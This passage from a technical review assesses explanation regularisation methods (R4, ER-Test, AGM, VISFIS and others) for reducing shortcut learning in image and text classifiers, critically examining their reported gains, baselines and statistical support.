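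Some of these figures may overstate how well the methods do. In any single run, the worst group's accuracy cannot exceed the average over groups. On the plant images, Rand-R4 has an average accuracy of 67.2 ± 8.2 and a worst-group accuracy of 66.5 ± 29.2. If the second figure were the mean of each run's worst class, the two classes would have to be almost equally accurate in every run, and the two spreads would be similar. More likely, it is the accuracy of whichever class did worse on average over the runs, in which case individual runs had a class with accuracy well below 66%. Taking the worst group in each run, as Heo and colleagues did, would lower the worst-group plant scores of R3 and Rand-R4 a lot and Cert-R4's very little, which would probably increase Cert-R4's lead.

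R4's reported advantage also depends partly on the choice of baselines. Ghitu and colleagues compared R4 with IBP-Ex but not with PGD-Ex, which together with the gradient penalty had given Heo and colleagues their best results on Decoy-MNIST and ISIC. In Ghitu and colleagues' rerun, IBP-Ex with R3 scored 76.0% on the plant images, lower than the 80.1% originally reported. Cert-R4's advantage shrinks from six points to two if the original figure is used.

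On the six-class subset of Salient ImageNet, with a pretrained ResNet-18, interval bounds are too loose to use. The comparison therefore omits IBP-Ex and includes no method that trains on altered inputs. Relative core sensitivity was 48.5 with ordinary training, 51.6 with R3, 62.4 with Rand-R4 and 68.5 with Adv-R4. Adv-R4 also kept the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training, while R3 lost over three points. Heo and colleagues reached a relative core sensitivity of 65.0 with PGD-Ex and the gradient penalty, starting from a similar baseline. Neither team gives a spread for these figures.

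### The version for text

For the film reviews, Ghitu and colleagues used BERT, an early language model that turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a vector called an embedding. The gradient penalty applies to the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of spurious words. An automatic method identifies these words by their correlation with one class.

A word cannot change by a small amount, so the neighbourhood of a review consists of versions with spurious words replaced. Rand-R4 randomly replaces spurious words with others from the same list, repeats this several times and takes the largest value of each gradient entry. Adv-R4 goes through the spurious words in order and replaces each with the listed word that produces the largest gradient. Like the stated objective, both use the gradient itself rather than its change.

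Ordinary training gave 50.0% average accuracy, the same as guessing. Its worst-group accuracy of 0.1% would be expected if the network classified by the inserted word alone and the groups were the combinations of label and word. Average accuracy rose to 71.4 ± 2.3% with R3 and 86.8 ± 2.7% with Adv-R4, a clear difference, although worst-group accuracy varied widely between runs.

If both inserted words are on the list, a replacement can switch a review from one value of the shortcut to the other, which meets the requirement on the radius. But the method measures gradients only at the words, not on the path between their embeddings, so the mean value inequality no longer applies. The cubic from the earlier example has zero gradient at both ends but different outputs there. The improvement on Decoy IMDB is therefore empirical and not guaranteed.

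### Fragility of the trained networks

Ghitu and colleagues also measured how stable their networks' gradients were. For each feature, they computed certified lower and upper bounds on the gradient within the neighbourhood, then averaged the distance between the bounds to get a measure of fragility. The table gives fragility for masked features, followed by core features.

| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
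|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 497 / 332 | 6,742 / 7,919 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 4,011 / 4,411 |
| R3 | 4.4 / 7.7 | 5,763 / 5,812 | 0.0017 / 0.002 | 4,520 / 4,657 |
| IBP-Ex and R3 | 3.4 / 6.4 | 2,892 / 3,685 | 2.9 / 3.1 | 1,105 / 1,223 |
| Rand-R4 | 2.1 / 6.2 | 3,790 / 3,800 | 1.4 / 1.6 | 1,286 / 1,307 |
| Adv-R4 | 2.0 / 6.3 | 3,505 / 3,559 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 1,788 / 2,440 |
| Cert-R4 | 0.93 / 39 | 1.3 / 454 | 0.90 / 1.1 | 89 / 98 |

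The results on Decoy-MNIST support the idea behind R4, since methods with lower masked fragility almost always have higher worst-group accuracy. Cert-R4 also constrains the core features much less than the other penalties do. On Decoy DERM, Cert-R4 again has by far the lowest masked fragility and the highest accuracy. Among the other penalised networks, fragility varies by a factor of two while accuracy stays around 70%. Part of the contrast comes from the measure, because the figures are upper bounds that grow looser in deeper networks, and Cert-R4 is the only R4 variant that trains directly on interval bounds for the gradient.

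The relation between masked fragility and worst-group accuracy does not hold on ISIC. R3 has the lowest masked fragility by a factor of 240, but its worst-group accuracy is 63.0%, compared with 78.2% for Rand-R4, whose fragility is about 800 times as high. The most fragile network in the table, trained with IBP-Ex and R3, reaches 70.9%. Adv-R4 is about as fragile as ordinary training but 15 points more accurate on the worst group.

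Ghitu and colleagues explain the R3 result by pointing to its core fragility, which is almost as low. They conclude that the network is insensitive to both the patch and the lesion and learns poorly from them. Its average accuracy is consistent with this explanation, at 72.5% compared with 82.0% for ordinary training. The scale of the outputs may also matter. Dividing all of a network's outputs by 100 divides its fragility by 100 without changing any predictions, so low fragility may only mean that the outputs are small.

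The ratio of masked to core fragility does not depend on scale. On ISIC it lies between 0.84 and 0.94 for every method and does not track accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues read a low ratio as a sign that a network relies more on core features, but fragility measures how much a gradient varies, not how large it is, so a network with a large but constant gradient in the patch would have zero fragility there.

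### Missing and faulty masks

Drawing masks is laborious, so Ghitu and colleagues tested the methods with fewer of them. On Decoy-MNIST, Cert-R4 kept its worst-group accuracy until no masks were left, while R3 and IBP-Ex deteriorated quickly. The comparison is not entirely fair to R3 and IBP-Ex, because the researchers reduced weight decay along with the share of masks, and with fixed weight decay the number of masks hardly affected these older methods. When the researchers shrank the training set along with its masks, Cert-R4 lost less than ten points on both Decoy-MNIST and Decoy DERM.

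The team then damaged a growing share of the masks in four ways: enlarging them, shrinking them, shifting them slightly while still overlapping the patch, or moving them far away from it. Enlarged masks harmed R4 the most, because it then penalises core features too. Shifted and misplaced masks also harmed it, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are larger. Shrunken masks made little difference, perhaps because the intact masks on other images still covered the whole patch. If every mask were too small, a network could read the patch's shade from the uncovered pixels.

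R3 and IBP-Ex lost accuracy at nearly the same rate whatever the type of mask damage. They did worse than Cert-R4 with shrunken, shifted or misplaced masks but slightly better with enlarged ones. R4 suppresses the gradient throughout a neighbourhood, so if a mask wrongly marks a core feature, R4 suppresses that feature more thoroughly too. Ghitu and colleagues advise making masks accurate before collecting more of them.

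Even accurate masks cover only the shortcuts that someone has noticed. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a network prevented from using one shortcut may rely more on another. In the skin images, the other shortcut could be the smaller scale of the patched images, which a mask over the patch does not cover.

### Larger networks

Cert-R4 performed best with small networks, which had one hidden layer of 512 units for Decoy-MNIST and four convolutional and three fully connected layers for Decoy DERM. When Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, Cert-R4's accuracy fell rapidly, though its fragility stayed close to zero. The deeper networks thus satisfied the constraint on their gradients without classifying well. The team suggests that the method may need new settings for each architecture and that loosening the constraint during training might help.

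Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 worked better in deeper networks, and in some architectures their worst-group accuracy was 40 points higher than that of R3 or IBP-Ex. They can run on any differentiable network, but each example needs many passes through it, and with few samples or steps they may badly underestimate the maximum. Ghitu and colleagues name large models with few masks and little computing power as the hardest case for R4.

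Later work on attribution stability suggests that this kind of training can require less computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tested ways of reducing curvature in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on 224-by-224-pixel photographs. An implicit penalty made attributions about as stable as an explicit one with roughly a quarter of the training computation, though it may reduce accuracy. These penalties are meant to stabilise attributions, not remove shortcuts, and a network can have perfectly stable attributions while relying on a patch.

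## Tests on text from other domains

The film reviews with an inserted "spielberg" or "jonah", on which Adv-R4 did well, test a shortcut shift. Most experiments on text instead test a domain shift, where nobody knows beforehand which of the words a classifier uses are shortcuts. The annotations also differ, since people usually mark the words that justify the label. Training then raises the attribution of these words and lowers that of all others. The masked gradient penalty is less strict because it doesn't require large gradients on relevant features.

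### ER-Test

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported the most favourable results. They fine-tuned BigBird, a 2020 transformer built for long inputs, on SST, a set of short film reviews with rationales. They tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, and Movies, a set of much longer film reviews. Their second task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained on e-SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, and tested on MNLI, which mixes written and spoken text on many subjects. Each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

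For most experiments they used Input×Gradient, which multiplies a word's embedding by the gradient with respect to that embedding, and they converted the result to a score between 0 and 1. A second loss term compares these scores with the rationale, in which marked words have the value 1 and all others 0. Joshi and colleagues tried six versions of this term:

- Squared error and absolute error average the squared or absolute differences.
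- The Huber loss switches between the two, but for scores between 0 and 1 it always equals half the squared error.
- The order loss only requires every marked word to score higher than every unmarked one. If a marked word scores 0.6 and two unmarked words score 0.5 and 0.4, the order loss is zero, while the absolute error is 0.43.
- Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence have printed formulas that coincide for rationales made of zeros and ones. Their results differ, so the code presumably departs from the formulas.

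The table gives accuracy for the two sentiment sets and macro-F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) for the two inference sets. All values are percentages.

| Explanation loss | SST (in-domain) | Movies | e-SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Squared error | 94.3 | 90.0 ± 5.6 | 79.0 | 54.2 ± 2.7 |
| Absolute error | 94.1 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
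| Cross-entropy | 94.2 | 92.0 ± 7.0 | 79.1 | 53.7 ± 4.2 |
| Huber | 94.2 | 91.8 ± 3.8 | 79.0 | 54.0 ± 3.1 |
| Order | 94.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| KL divergence | 94.6 | 93.0 ± 2.2 | 73.7 | 46.6 ± 1.4 |
| Squared error on attention | 94.7 | 95.8 ± 1.2 | 76.0 | 48.6 ± 2.6 |
| KL divergence on attention | 94.3 | 96.7 ± 0.8 | 77.4 | 49.7 ± 2.5 |

Accuracy on SST hardly changes, while transfer to MNLI improves by six to nine points under five of the six losses on Input×Gradient. The best loss depends on the task. Order loss does best on MNLI but lowers average accuracy on all three sentiment datasets from other domains, including a drop from 92.1% to 88.0% on Yelp. A developer could not predict these drops from accuracy on SST, where order loss does slightly better than absolute error.

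Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people edit test examples slightly so that the correct label changes. Scores on the sentiment contrast set were 3.3 points lower than on the unedited reviews after ordinary training, and 1.3 points lower after training with the absolute error loss. On template sentences that test single abilities, the absolute error loss reduced the failure rate for one type of negation from 60% to 37%, but none of the losses consistently helped when the test swapped names or places.

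Their hate-speech experiment is closest to training with masks. Classifiers for this task tend to treat any mention of a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", as a sign of hatred. The researchers therefore used a ready-made list to mark such words as irrelevant, and trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum. On posts from another site, Gab, order loss raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%. It also roughly halved a measure of how unevenly false alarms are spread across groups, both in-domain and on two outside data sets. The other four losses in this test made that measure worse on all three data sets. Explanation regularisation can thus reduce reliance on a known shortcut in text, but whether it does depends on the loss.

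### How much of the gain comes from the rationales

In their appendix, Joshi and colleagues recommend checking whether the explanation loss falls during training. If it does not, the attributions are not becoming more like the rationales, and they write that a slightly better task score is "likely a mirage caused by lucky random seeds". Their best sentiment result looks doubtful by this test, because the absolute error on SST fell by only 1.3% during training with the settings of the main experiments. The order loss fell by 48% but gave the worst transfer. Each loss has its own scale, so these percentages are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that closer agreement with rationales produced the gains.

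The researchers offer one piece of evidence to the contrary. Across checkpoints saved during training, a lower explanation loss went with higher accuracy on SST. But the explanation loss accounted for at most 11% of the variation in accuracy, and both measures can improve just because training continues.

Varying the amount of annotation gave similarly erratic results. With absolute error and rationales for a random 5% of the training reviews, accuracy on Movies was 92.4%. It was 86.2% with rationales for 15%, 89.8% for 50% and 95.5% for all of them. Raising the weight of the explanation loss from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 90.7%, and raising it to 100 brought accuracy back to 95.5%. Three runs per setting are probably too few to distinguish these differences from chance. Marking every word that appears in two general sentiment dictionaries worked about as well as using individual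 rationales, with an accuracy of 95.8% on Movies.

On natural language inference, the penalised models may have improved on MNLI because they learned the task better, rather than because they relied less on shortcuts. The five losses on Input×Gradient that helped most on MNLI also raised performance on e-SNLI itself by about three points. Across the table, higher e-SNLI scores tend to go with higher MNLI scores, although KL divergence on Input×Gradient lowered the e-SNLI score without lowering the MNLI score.

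The baseline in *ER-TEST* was also weak. Without explanation regularisation, it reached a macro-F1 of 76.2% on e-SNLI and 46.2% on MNLI, compared with 90.5% and 74.8% in *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023). REFER trains a second network to pick out important words and pass them to the classifier. Adding losses for human rationales and for faithfulness raised the agreement between the chosen words and the rationales from 0.25 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, but macro-F1 on MNLI fell to 74.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 67.1% to 66.1%, on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written so that shortcuts such as word overlap give the wrong answer. REFER does not penalise attributions, so it is only indirect evidence, but it shows that rationales can fail to improve out-of-distribution performance when the baseline is stronger.

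### Satisfying the explanation loss without changing the evidence

An attribution used in training can come to match the rationales while the model still relies on other words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked for this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by measuring the trained models with attributions not used in training. They again used BigBird and SST, with 15 runs per method, and tested on Movies, Yelp, Amazon film and television reviews, and IMDB film reviews.

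They trained with three attributions: top-layer attention, which covers only the last layer of the network; attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers; and Input×Gradient, which also depends on the whole network. They used two more techniques, ALTI and DecompX, only for measurement. ALTI estimates how much each word contributes to the attention output in every layer and then combines the layers. DecompX splits each internal vector into one part per input word and carries these parts through the network. One version stops at the last layer, and the other continues through the final classifier. In a test that deleted words from the input, ALTI and both versions of DecompX were more faithful than the three attributions used in training.

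Their main measure of plausibility is the percentage chance that a random marked word scores higher than a random unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. For top-layer attention, plausibility was 35.6 after ordinary training and 78.6 when an explanation loss on this attention was added. When the scores came from DecompX with the classifier, however, plausibility went from 58.5 to 58.4. The loss had made the attention much more like the rationales but had hardly changed which words contributed to the prediction.

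For example, suppose a review contains a marked word A and an unmarked word B. In a transformer, each word has a position whose vector changes from layer to layer, and the classifier uses the final vector of a special summary position. If A's position attends only to B in a lower layer, its vector becomes a mixture of both words. If the summary position then attends only to A's position in the top layer, top-layer attention is 1 for A and 0 for B. This matches the rationale perfectly, but the vector that the summary position receives also contains information about B.

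Attention rollout detects the mixture. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, because part of every vector bypasses the attention step, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. If the summary position attends only to itself in the lower layer, rollout gives A and B 0.25 each and leaves 0.5 on the summary position. To satisfy a loss on rollout, the network would have to change the lower layer too.

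Layer-by-layer measurements fit this account. The attention loss made attributions more plausible only in the top layer, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model's use of other words was hidden in the lower layers. ALTI is a partial exception because its plausibility rose from 59.0 to 64.5, but ALTI includes the top layer's attention.

Top-layer attention can be misleading even about the input it is computed on during training, whereas the gradient of the cubic in the earlier example was misleading only about other inputs. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

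### Forcing the model to use the marked words

Losses on rollout and Input×Gradient are harder to satisfy in this way. At first they raised the plausibility of rollout only from 27.9 to 28.7, and that of Input×Gradient from 50.7 to 53.8. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen settings and checkpoints by validation losses that gave weight to classification, and the explanation loss stayed far above what the network could reach. For rollout it was 0.064, compared with 0.032 when they trained on the explanation loss alone.

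They therefore set a limit b on the explanation loss and solved

minimise L_cls(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b

where L_cls is the classification loss and L_expl the explanation loss. They set b close to the lowest explanation loss they had been able to reach, so agreement with the rationales took priority and classification had to make do with what remained.

The table compares this constrained training with joint training, which minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. The plausibility columns use SST validation data, and the last three columns give macro-F1 in per cent.

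| Training | Plausibility of the trained attribution | Plausibility by DecompX, with / without classifier | SST test | Movies | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 58.5 / 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 58.4 / 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 28.7 | 58.6 / 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 |
| Joint, Input×Gradient | 53.8 | 58.0 / 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 |
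| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 57.6 / 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 |
| Constrained, rollout | 89.1 | 76.9 / 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, Input×Gradient | 81.5 | 61.3 / 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 |

Constraining attention still did not change the plausibility of DecompX attributions. Constraining rollout raised the plausibility of every attribution, including DecompX without the classifier, which rose from 57.5 to 81.3, so these models do seem to rely more on the marked words. However, their macro-F1 fell by three points on SST and by one to two and a half points on the four outside data sets. Constraining Input×Gradient gave even worse results, and only about one in three of those runs reduced both losses, so the team had to train extra models to get 15 that did.

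The improvements outside the training domain came instead from joint training, which barely changed the evidence the models used. Joint training on attention raised the average on all four outside sets, by 2.1 points on Movies and by less than one point on each of the others. Ferreira and colleagues note that the averages rose largely because fewer runs did very badly. That is useful to a developer, but these measurements don't support the usual explanation for the improvement, that the classifier has learned to rely on the words people mark.

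The constrained results do not prove that relying on marked words is harmful in itself. The constraint is extreme, and a milder shift towards the rationales might help. An algorithm derived the SST rationales from sentiment labels on phrases, so they may also omit words that a reader needs, such as a negation. But when the team gradually increased the weight λ of the explanation loss from 0 to 100, they found no range in which lowering one loss also lowered the other. On SST, the classification loss rose as the explanation loss fell, more steeply for rollout than for attention.

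Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual runs and found that a model's performance on other domains had no clear relation to its plausibility on SST, its plausibility on those domains, or its accuracy on SST. The Movies reviews were too long for DecompX and ALTI, so the comparison on that dataset uses only Input×Gradient.

### The same setting in both studies

Both teams trained BigBird on SST with absolute error on Input×Gradient and tested it on Movies. Joshi and colleagues report that its score rose from 89.8% to 95.5%, and Ferreira and colleagues report a rise from 91.0% to 91.1%.

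The choice of metric cannot explain this. The first pair of figures is accuracy and the second is macro-F1, but the two measures are nearly equal on balanced data, and half of the Movies reviews used by Ferreira and colleagues are positive. For example, a model that classified every positive review correctly and misclassified a fifth of the negative ones would have an accuracy of 90.0% and a macro-F1 of 89.9%.

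The number of runs matters much more. Results of ordinary training on Movies vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points in one study and 4.4 in the other, so a single bad run can pull down an average of three. Based on the reported spreads, the standard error of the improvement is about 4.0 points in *ER-TEST* and 1.4 points in the later study. The 5.7-point gain in *ER-TEST* is therefore only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The later study found a gain of 0.1 points over 15 runs, which would be unlikely if the true gain were more than about three points. The two results are statistically compatible, and together they suggest a small effect or none.

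The two studies processed attributions differently, so they are not exact replications. Joshi and colleagues multiplied the raw attributions by 100 before converting them to scores, while Ferreira and colleagues scaled them to a fixed overall length and ignored their sign. This may matter, because without the factor of 100, Joshi and colleagues got 88.7% accuracy on Movies, no better than with ordinary training. The findings on attention are more consistent. Using it improved average results on Movies in both studies, though with different explanation losses.

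Both rely on one model, which is a weakness. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the attention of BERT, ModernBERT, GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 110 to 160 million parameters to match human rationales. The rationales helped BERT in a cross-domain task, detecting arguments on topics absent from the training data, but the results were inconsistent across tasks and models. An improvement with one model is therefore weak evidence that another will improve.

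### Training signals without human rationales

Recent methods try to avoid annotation by taking the training signal from a model. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) introduced Attribution-Guided Masking (AGM), which uses the classifier's own attributions. For each training text, AGM computes Input×Gradient at the last layer of a RoBERTa network, flags the quarter of the words with the largest scores as potentially spurious, and penalises the squares of those scores. An optional second term trains the network to represent the text in the same way when the flagged words are replaced.

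The penalty does not distinguish shortcuts from core features. In a positive review, "wonderful" may well be among the highest-scoring words, and AGM would penalise it as it would a hashtag. Without the optional term, the method discourages the network from relying heavily on any small set of words, which resembles general smoothing more than the removal of a known shortcut.

Harkare and colleagues trained on three of four domains (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets), tested on the fourth, and repeated this with eight seeds. Their main measure was the gap between F1 on the training domains and F1 on the new one. For tweets, the hardest case, the gap was 0.244 with AGM and between 0.238 and 0.264 with four established methods for domain shift, including IRM and GroupDRO. AGM's F1 on the tweets was 0.706, the same as IRM's, and the confidence intervals for these two methods'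 gaps overlap widely.

The gap can also be misleading. All methods scored higher on product reviews than on their training domains, and the measure counts this increase as a gap too. AGM therefore appears better than GroupDRO on product reviews, with a gap of 0.021 against 0.033, even though its F1 was lower, at 0.935 against 0.944. AGM with both terms had the lowest F1 of the five methods on product and hotel reviews.

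A control with randomly chosen words gives some support for using attributions. Its gap on tweets was 0.261 ± 0.020, compared with 0.244 ± 0.015 for AGM with both terms, though there was no clear difference on the other three domains. The experiments lack a more important control, an ordinary RoBERTa trained on the same three domains. Each reported RoBERTa baseline was trained on only one domain. Even so, the one trained on product reviews reached an F1 of 0.710 on tweets, slightly above AGM's 0.706, and an older BERT model reached 0.720. The experiments therefore do not show that AGM transfers better than ordinary training.

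Harkare and colleagues offer heatmaps as evidence that AGM changes what the model uses. The scores of usernames and slang shrink in these maps, but they computed the maps with the same technique and at the same layer as the penalty, so a network that still relied on usernames and slang through its lower layers could produce the same result. They also tried to predict transfer from attributions, without success. They measured in three ways how much a model's average attributions differed between two domains, and no measure had a correlation above 0.21 with the performance gap.

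*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) takes the signal from a large language model instead. The task is to recognise what a user wants, such as setting an alarm or checking one. The method gives Llama-3-8B the list of possible classes, deletes random sets of words from a request, and records how the probability of the correct class changes. A linear regression on these changes scores each word. The method then combines these scores with LIME scores from Llama and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa model, and trains a new RoBERTa so that its integrated gradients match the combined scores.

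On Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank, this raised ordinary test accuracy only from 92.6% to 93.5%. It raised accuracy from 70.3% to 85.0% on requests that GPT-4o had altered by adding keywords from an easily confused class or replacing the original keywords with them. With only five training examples per class, accuracy on altered requests rose by 3.0 to 8.3 points on three data sets.

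This test is closer to a shortcut shift than a domain shift, because the requests still come from the same data sets. It may also favour the method, since the keywords and confusable classes come from the same Llama-based scores that supply part of the training signal. The correct labels are also uncertain, because when keywords are swapped, GPT-4o is prompted to make the request belong to the other class. If it succeeds, the original label is wrong. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* reports no test on text from another source, no control with random word scores and no variation between seeds, so its gains on altered requests do not show whether better attributions help a classifier in a new domain.

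## Tests on images whose shortcut changes

In most of the text experiments, nobody knew beforehand which words were shortcuts. With images, researchers can create a shortcut by choosing which pictures go into the training set, then reverse it in the test set. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, did this with chest X-rays. They expected that training a network to use the right anatomy would improve both its heatmaps and its accuracy on shifted data.

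### Chest X-rays with a reversed correlation

One task was to detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in images from two imaging centres. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre, and in the test data 90% came from the other. A network that recognises the centre therefore does well in training and badly in the test. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where earlier work had found that networks used the patients' shoulders. The other task was to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the masks were boxes around the affected parts of the lungs.

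Viviano and colleagues compared the masked gradient penalty with four other methods that use the masks. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it outside the mask. ActDiff runs each image through the network twice, once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises the distance between the two internal representations. An adversarial method trains a second network to tell these representations apart and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled images.

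The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), with standard deviations over ten runs. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Overlap is the intersection of the mask and the most highly attributed pixels divided by their union, with input gradients as the attributions.

| Method | Cardiomegaly AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 |
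| Masked gradient penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |

Several methods improved the AUC, but their heatmaps did not reliably improve with it. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell slightly, and GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. On cardiomegaly, training on shuffled images gave the highest AUC, even though the resulting heatmaps put more weight on the shoulders than the ordinary network's did. This is possible because a heatmap shows that a network responds to a region but not whether the response follows the shortcut. Training on shuffled images never paired an intact shoulder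 with a label, so the network could not learn which kind of shoulder went with illness, but it could still respond to shoulders at test time in ways unrelated to the label.

The masked gradient penalty did not help on either task. The automatic search for settings chose the lowest penalty weight allowed, 0.0001, on both tasks, so the penalty was almost switched off. Fixing the weight at 1 in a further experiment gave no improvement either.

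Overlap and AUC did rise together across runs in a synthetic test, where the network had to count crosses and a box in the corner revealed the answer. That shortcut occupied one small area, whereas two imaging centres can differ in contrast or exposure over the whole picture, including inside the circle. On cardiomegaly, a network trained without the link between centre and illness reached an AUC of 0.93. The best mask-based method reached 0.77, closing less than a third of the gap. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image, but they caution that their data sets were small and their shifts large.

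The gains depended partly on how Viviano and colleagues chose the settings. They had tuned every method on validation data with the reversed correlation. When the validation data instead matched the training data and the penalty weights were fixed at 1, GradMask (0.74) and shuffled images (0.78) kept most of their gains over ordinary training (0.64) on cardiomegaly. On pneumonia, however, ActDiff fell to 0.33, below ordinary training at 0.37. The team recommends validating on data from a different environment, which does not require knowing what causes the shift.

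### Plausible explanations that are also faithful

In *VISFIS* (2022), Ying, Hase and Bansal argued that plausible heatmaps do not always accompany correct predictions because plausibility matters only if the explanation is also faithful. If a heatmap does not reflect what the model uses, its agreement with a human is not evidence about the prediction.

They worked on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Their models receive a list of detected objects rather than pixels, and the annotations mark which objects matter for the question. Their method, also called VISFIS, adds four objectives to the task loss:

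- Sufficiency trains the model to give the right answer when it receives only the relevant objects.
- Uncertainty trains it to spread its confidence evenly over all answers when it receives only irrelevant objects.
- Invariance penalises attributions on irrelevant objects, much like the masked gradient penalty.
- Alignment rewards similarity between the model's attributions and the human marks.

On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, accuracy under shift rose from 36.8% with ordinary training to 43.8% with all four objectives. It fell to 33.3% when random marks replaced the real ones. Alignment alone reached 41.6%, sufficiency 40.9%, invariance 38.9% and uncertainty 38.3%. On two sets of real photographs, accuracy improved by about 2.5 to 3 points.

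To test their account of plausibility, Ying and colleagues examined about four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI. Among predictions with the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. Among those with the least faithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relation to correctness. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and it does not show that making explanations more plausible makes answers more accurate. The full method had the highest accuracy, but its average plausibility was 22.7, compared with 28.8 for ordinary training.

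Their results also give little help to a developer who has no shifted test data. Across many models, ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under shift, and adding measures of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance did not improve the prediction. The shift is only indirectly relevant to image masks, because it changed how common each type of question was, not the kind of image.

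### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the same four objectives with shortcuts in the images themselves. They placed small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on photographs from CIFAR-10, and the network had to name the garment. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the type of background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. The outline of the garment served as the mask.

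The shortcut matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test data it matched in 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Even at 95%, about 1,000 of the 20,000 training images contradicted the shortcut, whereas the skin images include no such counterexamples.

The team trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For sufficiency, the network also had to classify each garment with the background replaced by the data set's average colour. For uncertainty, its prediction had to be uncertain when a circle covered the garment. Invariance and alignment used the absolute values of input gradients, scaled to sum to 1. Invariance penalised the share outside the garment, and alignment compared the whole map with the mask.

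Because of this scaling, these penalties differ from the masked gradient penalty. Suppose the gradients on a patch and on the garment each sum to 1, so the patch has a 50% share. If the network raises the garment's total to 9, the patch's share falls to 10%, even though the network's response to the patch hasn't changed. The scaling does prevent a network from reducing the penalty by shrinking all its gradients equally.

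Dembinsky and colleagues separately measured accuracy when the shortcut no longer matched the class, how much the model relied on the garment or the shortcut, the plausibility of the heatmaps, and faithfulness.

Sufficiency improved accuracy most clearly, with average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points. Invariance and alignment gained at most 1.6 points on average. The improvements were largest for strong patch and background shortcuts. With weak shortcuts or none, training on the masks made little difference. Uncertainty rarely helped. Combining all four objectives did not reliably keep the gains of the best single objective, contrary to the result in *VISFIS*. Accuracy often fell on test data where the shortcut still held, as one would expect when a network uses the shortcut less. The transformer showed the same pattern but had less room to improve.

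The team chose each method's penalty weight by its accuracy on the shifted test set, according to the main text, or on the validation set, according to an appendix. Choosing on the test set inflates every method's measured accuracy. They tried five weights with five runs each and reported medians. Even if the weight made no difference, the best of the five medians would exceed the ordinary network's by about 0.6 times the standard deviation between runs. This bias hardly affects the comparison between methods, and it strengthens the negative result, because attribution penalties achieved little even with weights chosen on the shifted data. A much stronger penalty might have done more, since the invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss, but the attributions changed at small weights and then levelled off.

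The team measured how much each network relied on the garment rather than the shortcut by subtracting its accuracy on shortcut-only images from its accuracy on garment-only images. Training for sufficiency raised this difference most reliably. However, the test favours sufficiency, because the garment-only images have the same average-colour background as images used in that training, while the other networks had not trained on such images. Accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is the fairer comparison.

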